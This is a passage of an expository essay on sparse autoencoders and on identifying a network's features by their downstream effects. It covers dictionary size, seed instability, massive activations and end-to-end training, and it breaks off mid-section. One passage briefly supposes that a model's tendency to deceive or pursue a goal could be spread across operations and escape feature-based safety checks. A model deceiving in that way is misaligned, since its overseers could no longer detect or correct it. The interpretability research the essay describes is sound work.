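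Peng, Kleinberg and Garg agree that small dictionaries mix atoms together, and call the mixtures molecules. Their example is a family of "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the whole family, the best choice is a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent is active for pets in general. With three, a latent for "pet" returns. They saw this pattern in a latent for the letter "a" at the start of a word. It was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 latents, 24% in one of 2,048, and 95% in one of 131,072. The dip disappeared when they allowed as many active latents in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest, so the main cause may have been too tight a limit on the number of active latents.

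The two theories differ on very large dictionaries. According to Dorrell, splitting continues until every ray of the data has its own latent, where a ray is a set of activations that differ only in strength. The single latent for (2.6, 0.8) was an example. According to the recovery principle, general features return and stay. The theories differ because they measure sparsity differently. A penalty on total strength always favours one combined latent over two separate ones, while a fixed limit of K active latents doesn't penalise strength. Complete splitting would also need dictionaries far wider than any in use. The theories are therefore compatible, and together they imply that whether "dog" is on the list depends partly on how the loss measures sparsity.

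Even when the general feature does return, its direction is not fully settled. If a child atom is active only when its parent is, then

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

for any λ ≥ 0, where a₁ and z₁ are the direction and strength of the parent, and a₂ and z₂ those of the child. Both sides describe the same activation, and the latents are active on exactly the same inputs. But adding a₂ to an activation is a different intervention from adding a₂ − λa₁, which also takes away some of the parent. Two dictionaries can therefore agree completely about when "labrador" is present and disagree about what steering with it does.

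The list also depends on the data. Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, on English web text and found no pair among about 3,700 latents that broke the conditions for an optimal dictionary. Some pairs broke them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active across French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active, though the two varied separately in English. A dictionary trained on French would therefore have to divide them differently.

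### Same data, different random start

The learned list changes with the SAE's random initial weights, even when the data and dictionary size stay the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and the same data in the same order. Only the initial weights, set by the random seed, differed. About 52% of the latents in a run had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a match in at most 5% of them.

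The directions of the unstable latents lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace that is much the same from run to run, so these latents aren't simply noise. To test whether such a subspace could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions crowded into one plane. Different runs agreed almost perfectly on the other 80 directions, but latents for the crowded ones reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but divided it up differently. In cases like this, it makes more sense to treat the plane, rather than any latent in it, as a unit of the network.

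Unstable latents also affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted randomly chosen latents from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Deleting unstable latents hurt predictions less than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many were deleted. Unstable latents tend to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

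More training reduces instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. How the SAE limits activity matters more. With a penalty on activation strength instead of TopK, only 0.3% of latents were unstable and 81% were stable, although the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations rather than 89%. A researcher can therefore make the learned list more reproducible by changing how the SAE limits activity, without learning anything new about the network.

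A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the stable latents are real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the latents still scored well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a latent is real. Recurrence is better evidence because it at least distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one.

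Reproducibility also takes more data than reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such dictionaries converge as data grows, but only by assuming that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, which more data can't guarantee.

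### Massive activations

Massive activations can make comparisons between runs misleading. These are enormous values that most language models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions, and they give the attention mechanism somewhere harmless to attend. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that they cause 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along one direction.

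A TopK SAE can rebuild this component in many ways. Suppose it is (10, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) can produce it at strength 10. So can two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.33, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK does not penalize strength, so if both latents fit within the limit of k active latents, the two solutions are equally good, and different training runs find different ones.

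Ablation is then misleading. Deleting the first of the two latents leaves (5, −6.67), which has a large vertical component that the network never produced. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Most of the harm came from broken cancellation. In the four models tested, deleting only the part of a latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction did 88 to 100% as much harm as deleting the whole latent.

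The remedy is to remove the dominant component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The choice of latents for steering also improved slightly. In one test, an intervention succeeded only if it switched the model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed and left the verb alone when another noun changed. The success rate with latents from the original top 50 was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, respectively, with latents from the new dictionaries.

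Removing the dominant component doesn't make the whole dictionary stable. Across all latents, the share with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Massive activations explain why the most important latents looked the least reproducible. They probably also explain the apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable latents matter more. The latents that rebuild the dominant direction rank near the top for importance but make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they hardly affect groups chosen at random.

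They also distort the usual measure of how complete a dictionary is. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B captured 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But most of the information about the text would be outside the dominant direction, and the SAE missed 33% of the variance there.

### A shovel and a yellow shovel

If latents are the network's features, adding an adjective to a noun should activate more latents without switching off those already active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns, each in the sentence "This is a …" with up to five adjectives before the noun. They recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the latents active for the bare noun, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

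SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, though absorption could still account for some of it, if a latent for yellow shovels replaced one for shovels. The adjectives usually didn't push the latents strongly in the opposite direction. On the noun, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero, as if their part of the activation had disappeared. Bolik and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on artificial data with known features could pass the test if they were wide enough.

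This result may mean that the SAE describes a stable "shovel" feature inconsistently, or that the network represents the word differently after an adjective. In some middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, which suggests that the model had already used the information and no longer represented it. The set of active latents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, requiring the same latent to be active is a stricter criterion than requiring the same thing to be present.

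### SAEs with random parts

Researchers usually judge dictionaries by standard tests rather than by whether they are unique. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how well an SAE does on these tests when it is barely allowed to learn a dictionary. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and, for comparison, others whose latent directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

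| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A "near random" direction, kept within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point, can still turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse on some tests, reconstructing 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. But they matched trained SAEs at reading a concept from one latent, with both scoring 0.70 at one sparsity setting. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

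The editing test comes closest to identifying features by their downstream effects. For example, it involves learning which latents to copy from a run on "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan. A good score shows that some combination of latents carries the fact, but not that any one of them is a unit, because a large set of nearly random directions can also add up to the right change.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it reconstructed about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43%, and three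 other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The SAEs recovered common directions first, which fits the recovery principle. The low totals don't refute it, because it applies only to dictionaries whose loss is close to the best possible, and an SAE that misses a third of the variance in exactly sparse data is far from that. But they do limit its practical value, because training should find the dictionaries the theorem describes, and for three of the four designs it didn't. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, which seems fair, since one design worked well on the simpler data.

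### Whether a complete list exists

There may be no right list for SAEs to find. The strong feature hypothesis is that all features are directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis) and that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both were true, a long enough list would completely describe what the network represents, and a safety team could in principle check it for anything dangerous.

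One objection is that concepts don't come in natural sizes. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. A longer list won't settle which, and may make things worse. With enough latents, a dictionary could have one for every distinct activation, which would be as detailed as possible but explain very little.

Another objection is that some internal variables play a role in a computation but represent nothing outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. If a network has variables like this, nobody will recognise them from the texts that activate them.

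The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know things without representing them explicitly. A chess program might prefer one move because a search through millions of positions favoured it. The program in a sense knows that the move is better, but it may have no internal state that records why. Dennett argued that some knowledge has to be like this, because a rule written inside a system still needs something to apply it, and if that were always another written rule, the chain of rules would never end. A network's tendency to deceive or to pursue a goal might likewise be spread over many operations without appearing on any list.

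Defenders of feature lists can answer some of these objections. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that larger dictionaries for embedding models had about as many general latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones, which counts against the worry that longer lists only get more detailed. By contrast, when they grouped the same data with an ordinary clustering method, every increase in the number of groups made the groups smaller. The counter is a problem for the claim that people can understand every item, but it could still be on the list. Dennett's argument is harder to answer. A defender can say that the list covers what the network represents at each layer, and that a separate account of how layers transform these items will cover the rest. That is reasonable, but a defender who says this has to give up the idea that a safety team could rely on the list alone.

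An incomplete list can still be useful, because one good latent is enough to show that a network represents a certain fact. But showing that the network represents nothing dangerous requires the whole list, and it also requires the strong hypothesis to be true.

### What would count as the network's own list

We would have good reason to treat a dictionary as the network's own list of features if retraining with other seeds, other data and larger sizes kept producing the same items and, beyond some size, no new ones. The dictionary should also clearly outperform SAEs with random parts and reconstruct activations accurately outside the dominant direction too. About half of the latents for GPT-2 reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed, and about 70% of those in a medium-sized dictionary for an embedding model reappear in a larger one. Nobody in these experiments found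 a size at which new items stopped appearing.

Agreement between dictionaries isn't enough on its own, because they share a training objective. If penalizing strength makes the loss lower when labradors are listed separately from all other dogs, every run will list them separately, and the runs will agree on a division that the network may not use. The latents in that case had the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0). Suppose a neuron in the next layer depends only on the first number in the activation. It responds to both latents, by 0.71 and 1 for each unit of strength, and treats every labrador as a dog. If the rest of the network did the same, "dog" would be the feature that matters at this point, even though no latent stood for it. Changing each latent in turn and measuring the effect on the next layer would reveal this, but the SAE's loss would not, because it doesn't depend on what the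 next layer does.

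## What it means to identify a feature by its effects

The dictionary at the end of the last section had separate latents for labradors and for other dogs, but the neuron reading the activation gave a value of 1 for a labrador, (1, 1), and also for any other dog, (1, 0). As far as that neuron's output goes, the two activations are interchangeable. The strict criterion of downstream effects turns this into a rule: two activations are the same for the network if and only if everything downstream treats them alike. In symbols,

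h ~ h′ if and only if F(h, c) = F(h′, c) for every c

Here h and h′ are two activation vectors that a layer might produce at one token position. The context c is whatever the same layer produces at the other positions, and F(h, c) is the full set of numbers the rest of the network computes from them. To test whether h and h′ are the same, a researcher runs the network, replaces h with h′, and compares everything the network computes afterward. If any result differs in any context, even slightly, h and h′ count as different. Practical work needs an approximate version of this test, but the strict one is easier to reason about.

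### Having an effect and having a meaning

The strict criterion is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a feature must have some effect on what the network does. The weaker claim requires only what Baker and colleagues call actual use. It rules out states that have no effect, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining states count as the same feature. If (2, 0) and (0, 2) both affect the output, both meet this requirement, and we still don't know whether they are one feature or two.

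Another weaker claim is that a feature's effects tell us what it means. This claim is about content, while the strict criterion is about vehicles, the internal states that carry content. A difference in one doesn't always bring a difference in the other. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* gives standard examples from philosophy. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus has two vehicles for one planet, and they lead to different behaviour. Another example is an imaginary planet whose rivers contain something that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there and a person here might have thoughts that play the same role in their behaviour but refer to different substances. Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a vector in a network represents, including the inputs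 that cause it, the outputs it leads to and the examples the network trained on. Someone could therefore accept the strict criterion for vehicles and still think that a feature's meaning depends mainly on what causes it.

*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* also defends something close to the strict criterion for human psychology. The philosopher Robert Rupert had suggested that strong activity in the brain's face area consists of many distinct representations of the same face, and that their number helps explain whether people report seeing a face. The paper replies that if later processes treat these states alike, the states are by definition realizers of a single vehicle, meaning different physical states that do the same job. Later processing can still depend on how many realizers are active, but not on which ones.

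### One reader, then two

A small example behaves in the same way. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and only one neuron reads it:

y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The activations (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give y = 1. They point in different directions, and a probe could easily tell them apart, but they count as one because nothing downstream distinguishes them. Moving a unit from a₁ to a₂ changes nothing, while adding a unit raises y to 2. Now add a second reader:

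z = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

| Activation | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |

With both readers, (2, 0) differs from (1, 1) and (0, 2), which remain the same as each other. A third reader, ReLU(a₂ − a₁), would separate those two, since it gives 0 for (1, 1) and 2 for (0, 2). Adding a reader can split a class of activations but can never merge two classes. Whether two activations count as the same therefore depends on which readers are included, and the full criterion includes everything in the rest of the network.

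There are too many classes to list. With y as the only reader, all activations whose numbers add up to 1 or less give y = 0 and belong to one large class. Above that threshold, each possible total, such as 1.5, 1.51 or 1.511, has its own class, which is a line in the plane. If z is added as a reader, then wherever y and z are both above zero, their values together determine a₁ and a₂, so every activation there is in a class of its own. The strict criterion separates the classes above the threshold because their effects differ, so treating them as a single feature at different strengths requires a further rule.

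The criterion also sorts whole activations, but we usually want to find something they have in common. In the toy network that classifies eggs and cubes, the four kinds of object produce four different sets of scores, so the criterion gives four classes. Redness isn't one of them, because a red cube and a red egg have different effects. To find redness, we have to apply the criterion to changes in activations. Switching the first number in the activation from −1 to 1 raises both red scores by 2 and lowers both blue scores by 2, whether the object is a cube or an egg, so the criterion counts it as the same change in both cases. The criterion therefore supports the description with four features when applied to activations, and the one with two when applied to changes. The effects match across objects only because each score is a simple sum. With a ReLU in between, the effect of a change can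 depend on the context.

### The case for the criterion

The argument for the strict criterion has four premises:

1. We want features in order to explain what the network does.
2. After a given layer, the rest of the network gets information about the input only through that layer's activations.
3. If swapping one activation for another never changes anything downstream, an explanation of what the network does has no need to distinguish them.
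4. If swapping them does change something, an explanation that treats them as the same will get that thing wrong.

The strict criterion therefore gives the coarsest division of activations that still allows correct predictions of every downstream effect. A finer division would add distinctions that make no difference to those effects.

Premise 2 is a fact about how these networks work. The example with one reader illustrates premise 3. Someone who knows that a₁ + a₂ = 2 can already predict y, and learning how the total divides between the two numbers won't improve the prediction. A list of separate rules for (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) may even hide the fact that only the total matters. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* makes the same point about brains, where grouping neural states into vehicles captures generalisations that we miss if we look only at the neurons. It quotes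 the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who describes the members of such a group as "importantly alike for internal processing".

Premise 4 is true but demanding, because a difference in the tenth decimal place of one neuron's output is enough to separate two activations.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. A safety researcher might want to know whether a model records a user's nationality even if nothing downstream uses it yet, because further training could connect it to the output. This researcher needs to know what a probe can read, and the strict criterion would discard that information. Baker and colleagues allow for such cases, since they hold that different notions of representation suit different research projects. So the argument shows that the strict criterion is the right one for explaining how a trained network behaves now, which is a large part of interpretability research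 but not all of it.

### Circularity

The criterion can become circular if we describe effects in terms of features. Suppose we say that two features are the same if they activate the same later features. If A activates only C and B activates only D, then whether A is the same as B depends on whether C is the same as D. If all we can say about C and D is what activates them, the rule doesn't settle either question. It allows all four features to be different, but it also allows A to be the same as B and C to be the same as D.

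Philosophers have argued about the same problem in the case of events. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints an essay from 1969 which proposed that two events are one and the same just when they share every cause and every effect:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z)

Davidson admitted that this criterion has an air of circularity, but pointed out that no identity sign appears on the right-hand side. Quine, in *Eventos y reificación*, the Spanish translation of a paper from 1985, agrees that the definition isn't circular but objects that it still can't tell events apart. The right-hand side refers to all events z, so it helps only if we can already say which of those are the same. Quine compares it to the rule that x and y are identical if they belong to the same classes, which is true but doesn't help us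 tell things apart, because we can distinguish classes only as well as we can distinguish their members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* explains that to find out whether two events have the same causes, we have to check whether those causes have the same effects, which include the two events we started with.

Davidson accepted the objection and adopted Quine's alternative, on which events are identical if they occupy the same places at the same times. On this view, if a metal ball rotates and warms up during the same minute, the rotation and the warming are one event. Quine was willing to accept that, along with the odd consequence that the ball's rotation heats the air around it. Interpretability researchers can't make the equivalent move of identifying features by the neurons they occupy, because in superposition many features share the same neurons, much as the rotation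 and the warming share the ball.

Horsten (2010) argues in *Impredicative Identity Criteria* that circularity alone is no reason to reject a criterion, and that a circular one can be true and informative even if nobody can use it to settle particular cases. The rule about A, B, C and D does rule out two distinct features with all the same causes and effects. But someone trying to explain a network needs a rule they can apply.

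Networks, unlike events, let us avoid this circularity by describing effects as numbers, as in "y = 1", without saying which features those numbers belong to. We pick out y by its weights, without needing to know whether it is a feature. The choice of coordinates doesn't matter, because two vectors that are equal in one coordinate system are equal in every other. Within a single run, the chain of effects ends at the logits, which we can tell apart by their tokens. If C raises the logit for "cat" and D raises the logit for "dog", then C and D are different, and so are A and B. The circularity objection therefore defeats only versions of the criterion that describe effects as features.

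Removing the circularity still doesn't give us a way to count features. Similarly, recognising the Pope's crown doesn't tell us how many crowns it contains. Davidson noted that events have the same problem, since nobody can say how many have happened since midnight, although anyone can count the rings of a bell.

### Holism

If features are defined by all their downstream effects, any change downstream can alter which features a layer has. Suppose the second reader's weights start at zero, so it never responds, and one training step changes them to 0.001 and −0.001. The activations (2, 0) and (1, 1) counted as the same before the step but count as different after it, even though the layer that produces them hasn't changed. Taken literally, this definition implies that every layer's features might change at every training step, and that two separately trained networks would have no features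 in common.

If features are identified by their effects, whether two features count as the same depends on which later components read them. Part of this dependence is harmless. Two keys are interchangeable if they open the same doors, and installing a new lock can change that without changing the keys. We can still call keys interchangeable if we say which locks we mean. Likewise, whether two features are the same has a definite answer once a researcher fixes the network and names the components that read them.

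Comparing features between networks is harder. If two language models share a vocabulary, a researcher can check whether an intervention in one has the same effect on the logits as an intervention in the other. But the effects will hardly ever match exactly in separately trained networks, so the strict criterion would classify almost all pairs of features as different, and only an approximate version is useful.

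### Later layers that compensate

Interventions can also mislead when later layers make up for what a researcher has removed. Suppose component A normally has the value 1, and a later component B serves as a backup:

B = ReLU(1 − A)

Suppose the logit for the correct answer is A + B. In a normal run, A is 1 and B is 0, so the logit is 1. If we ablate A by setting it to 0, B rises to 1 and the logit is still 1. A appears to have no effect if we look only at the logit, even though it contributed the whole logit in the normal run. This is like a house that would have burned down from either a grease fire or lightning, except that here B becomes active only once A is removed.

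This is a problem for judging features by the output alone. But the strict criterion compares everything downstream, including B. Since B changes from 0 to 1, the criterion correctly separates A = 1 from A = 0.

Researchers can also measure A's direct effect by holding B at its normal value during the ablation. The logit then drops from 1 to 0. Both measurements are correct. The total effect shows what would happen without A, and the direct effect shows what A contributed to this particular answer. The drawback of holding B fixed is that it creates a state in which A and B are both 0, which this network can never reach by itself.

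### Baselines and unnatural activations

A component's effect is defined only relative to an alternative value for that component. Common choices are zero, the component's average value, and a value resampled from a run on another input. Take the reader y again, and suppose that a₁ is 0 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half. On the present input the activation is (3, 0), so y = 2.

| Replacement for a₁ | Resulting y | Drop in y |
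|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Average value, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Resampled value | 0 or 2, equally often | 1 on average |

The same component in the same network therefore has an effect of 2, 1.5 or 1, depending on the baseline, and none of these is the true effect. Zero is a natural baseline if it means that something is absent, but for many components it doesn't. An average may be a value that the component never takes, as in this example. A resampled value is one that the component does take, but perhaps never together with the rest of the current activation.

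The strict criterion largely avoids this problem because it compares two activations directly, without a baseline. If h and h′ have the same results in a given context, their results also differ from those of any third activation by the same amount. Most published ablations instead measure what one part of an activation does, which requires a baseline. The results of two such ablations are comparable only if both use the same baseline.

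Deciding which activations and contexts the criterion should cover is harder. If it covers every possible vector, two activations could count as different because of a neuron that responds only in a state the network never enters. Deleting latents that rebuild massive activations caused a related problem, because it put the network into such a state. We could consider only activations that occur on real inputs, but then the answer depends on which inputs we collect. Suppose a₂ is at least as large as a₁ on every input in our collection. The second reader, z, will always be 0 on those inputs, and we'll conclude that only the total matters. That conclusion will be wrong for any new input that produces (2, 0). The narrower range is better for explaining behaviour on known kinds of input. Guarantees about unfamiliar inputs require the wider range, which includes some differences that will never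 matter.

### The next layer or the logits

The full criterion compares everything downstream, but experiments usually compare results at one chosen point, and the choice of point matters. Suppose the network with readers y and z then selects one of two tokens, with logits y + z and z.

| Activation | Next layer (y, z) | Logits | Probabilities | More likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 73%, 27% | First |
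| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 73%, 27% | First |
| (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 73%, 27% | First |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 88%, 12% | First |

The activations (2, 0) and (1, 1) produce different values at the next layer and different logits, but the same probabilities, because z raises both logits equally and softmax depends only on the gap between them. If we look only at which token is more likely, all four activations have the same effect.

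In a plain chain of layers, activations that agree at the next layer agree at every layer after it, because later layers receive nothing else. Comparing at a later layer can therefore merge classes of equivalent activations but not split them. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the old activation forward and each layer adds to it, so two different activations produce the same vector after the next layer only if that layer exactly cancels their difference. A strict comparison there would put nearly every activation in its own class. We could instead compare only what the next layer adds, but activations that agree on this may still have different effects further on if a later layer depends on a direction that the next layer doesn't.

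The logits are a convenient place to measure downstream effects, since they reflect the combined effect of all the layers in between and we already know which token each one stands for. The measurement should include logits at later token positions, however. Baker and colleagues note that an internal state may affect behaviour only after a delay, through memory. In a language model, the activation at a person's name might not affect the next token but still be needed fifty tokens later, when the name comes up again.

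If the goal is to predict or control what a model writes, it is reasonable to measure a feature's effects only on the logits, or even only on the probabilities. Understanding how the model arrives at its answer also requires measuring effects on the intermediate layers, because a component with a perfect backup has the same effect on the logits as one that does nothing.

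## Methods that find features from their effects

Researchers can't apply the strict criterion directly because they can't compare every pair of activations in every context. Each method instead uses downstream effects at one stage: training a dictionary, choosing among the latents of a trained dictionary, or describing what a latent does.

### Training on the output

Training on effects can change which latents an SAE learns, as the labrador example shows. An ordinary SAE learns separate latents for labradors, (1, 1), and for other dogs, (1, 0), although the next layer uses only the first number. If we instead train the SAE to preserve what the next layer computes, one latent with the direction (1, 0), at strength 1 for every dog, preserves that computation exactly. It reconstructs a labrador's activation incorrectly, as (1, 0), but the error has no effect downstream. It also needs a strength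 of only 1 for a labrador, rather than the 1.41 needed by the separate labrador latent, so the SAE learns a general "dog" latent.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced SAEs of roughly this kind. They run the model on a text and record its probabilities for the next token. Then they run it again, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's rebuilt version, and let the remaining layers continue. Training adjusts the SAE, but not the model, to minimize

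KL(ŷ, y) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here y and ŷ are the model's probabilities before and after the replacement. The KL divergence, the sum of ŷᵢ ln(ŷᵢ/yᵢ) over all tokens, is zero when y and ŷ are equal. If the replacement changes the probabilities of two tokens from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%, the divergence is about 0.08. The loss has the same penalty on latent strengths as an ordinary SAE's, but no reconstruction error term.

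Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the model reaches it in the same way. Suppose one neuron in the next layer responds to a₁ and another to a₂, and both raise the same logit equally. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) then produce the same output, so the SAE could reconstruct one as the other without changing the output. Something like this seems to happen, because activations in later layers ended up far from their original values. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version whose loss also includes the squared error at every later layer. This loss would penalize the swap in the example, because the wrong neuron would activate.

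They compared three SAEs for the sixth layer of GPT-2 that did similar damage to the model's predictions.

| What training preserves | Latents active at once | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

SAEs trained on the output needed fewer than half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to explain the same performance, partly because they drop distinctions that have little effect on the model's output. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the SAE trained to match later layers as well as the output had latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

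The tenth layer provides a clearer case, in which the ordinary SAE used hundreds of latents to track a direction that has almost no effect on the output after the first token. It had 593 latents that pointed away from the direction in which activations vary most, while the version matched to later layers had only two. This direction is nearly the same as that of the outlier activations at the first token, which are an instance of the massive activations described earlier. Braun and colleagues tested whether the direction matters elsewhere by replacing the component along it with one from another text at all later positions. The output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions of variation.

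Training on effects doesn't always give a coarser list of features, though. One group of latents, most of them active on the marker between documents, contained 48 from the SAE matched to later layers and two from the ordinary SAE. Training on effects can also make the rebuilt activations too short. Transformers rescale the residual stream before most components use it, so a short activation can still produce nearly the right output. After the first token, activations rebuilt by the SAE trained only on outputs had about 31% of their original length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE.

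*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that most of the improvement comes from finding different features. Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical budget. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss that an SAE causes. On Gemma-2-2B, it did at least as well as full end-to-end training at three of the four sparsity levels tested. Several other small corrections also helped, but combining them added little. One of them, restricted to a rank-two change in the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of the benefit. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to share a simple, easily corrected error, and a lower loss is weak evidence that the latents themselves have changed.

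In other tests of SAEs with a penalty on strength, the extra training made it easier to read a concept from one latent and to edit one fact without changing others, but harder to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses effects at a different point in training, by including gradients in the function that decides which latents are active. Its SAEs explained more of the output for a given size and sparsity, and their latents were better at raising the probability of a consistent set of tokens.

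### Training on contributions

End-to-end SAEs still take activations as their input. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, instead train an SAE on how much each neuron contributes to the output. They call the method CODEC. The simplest formula for the contribution of neuron j is

cⱼ = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is its activation and ∂y/∂hⱼ is the gradient, the rate at which the output y changes as hⱼ changes. A very active neuron can have a negative contribution, because it may lower the output.

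The formula can go wrong when the output isn't linear. For the reader y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) from the last section, the gradient with respect to a₁ at the activation (2, 0) is 1, so the formula gives a₁ a contribution of 2, although y is only 1. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline. From (0, 0) to (2, 0), the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the output.

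Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, in four steps:

1. Run the network on each of 50,000 images and take its highest logit as the output to explain.
2. Compute the contribution of every neuron in a layer with integrated gradients.
3. Add up the contributions within each channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image, and keep the positive contributions.
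4. Train an SAE on the resulting lists of numbers, one list per image.

Each item in the dictionary, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to push the output up together. To test the modes, they found the one most correlated with each image class and ablated its most heavily weighted channels. Ablating 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes for "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, this took fewer channels with modes learned from contributions than with modes learned from activations.

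The difference between correlation and effect was clearer in an image transformer. In its residual stream, activation modes were more closely correlated with the classes than contribution modes were. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the channels in an activation mode hurt other classes more than the correlated class. Ablating contribution modes did the most damage to the correlated class, although ablation worked less well overall than in ResNet-50. Activation modes would therefore be more useful for detecting which class is present, and contribution modes for finding what produces the network's answer.

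CODEC also discards information about which logit a channel affects. It measures contributions to whichever logit is highest, so a channel that adds 2 to "panda" on one image and 2 to "violin" on another gets the same number both times. A mode can therefore group contributions to different answers. Melander and colleagues have not yet trained such a dictionary on a language model, though they have timed how long it takes to calculate contributions on one.

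### Choosing latents by their gradients

When a dictionary already exists, researchers can use effects to pick out the latents that matter for a particular behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject-verb agreement in the small language model Pythia-70M. Their example compares "The teacher" with "The teachers", using the measure

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

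The exact effect of a latent is the change in m when the researcher runs the model on "The teacher" but patches in the latent's value from "The teachers". This takes a separate run for each latent. To save time, one can estimate the effect as

effect ≈ ∂m/∂a × (a_patch − a_clean)

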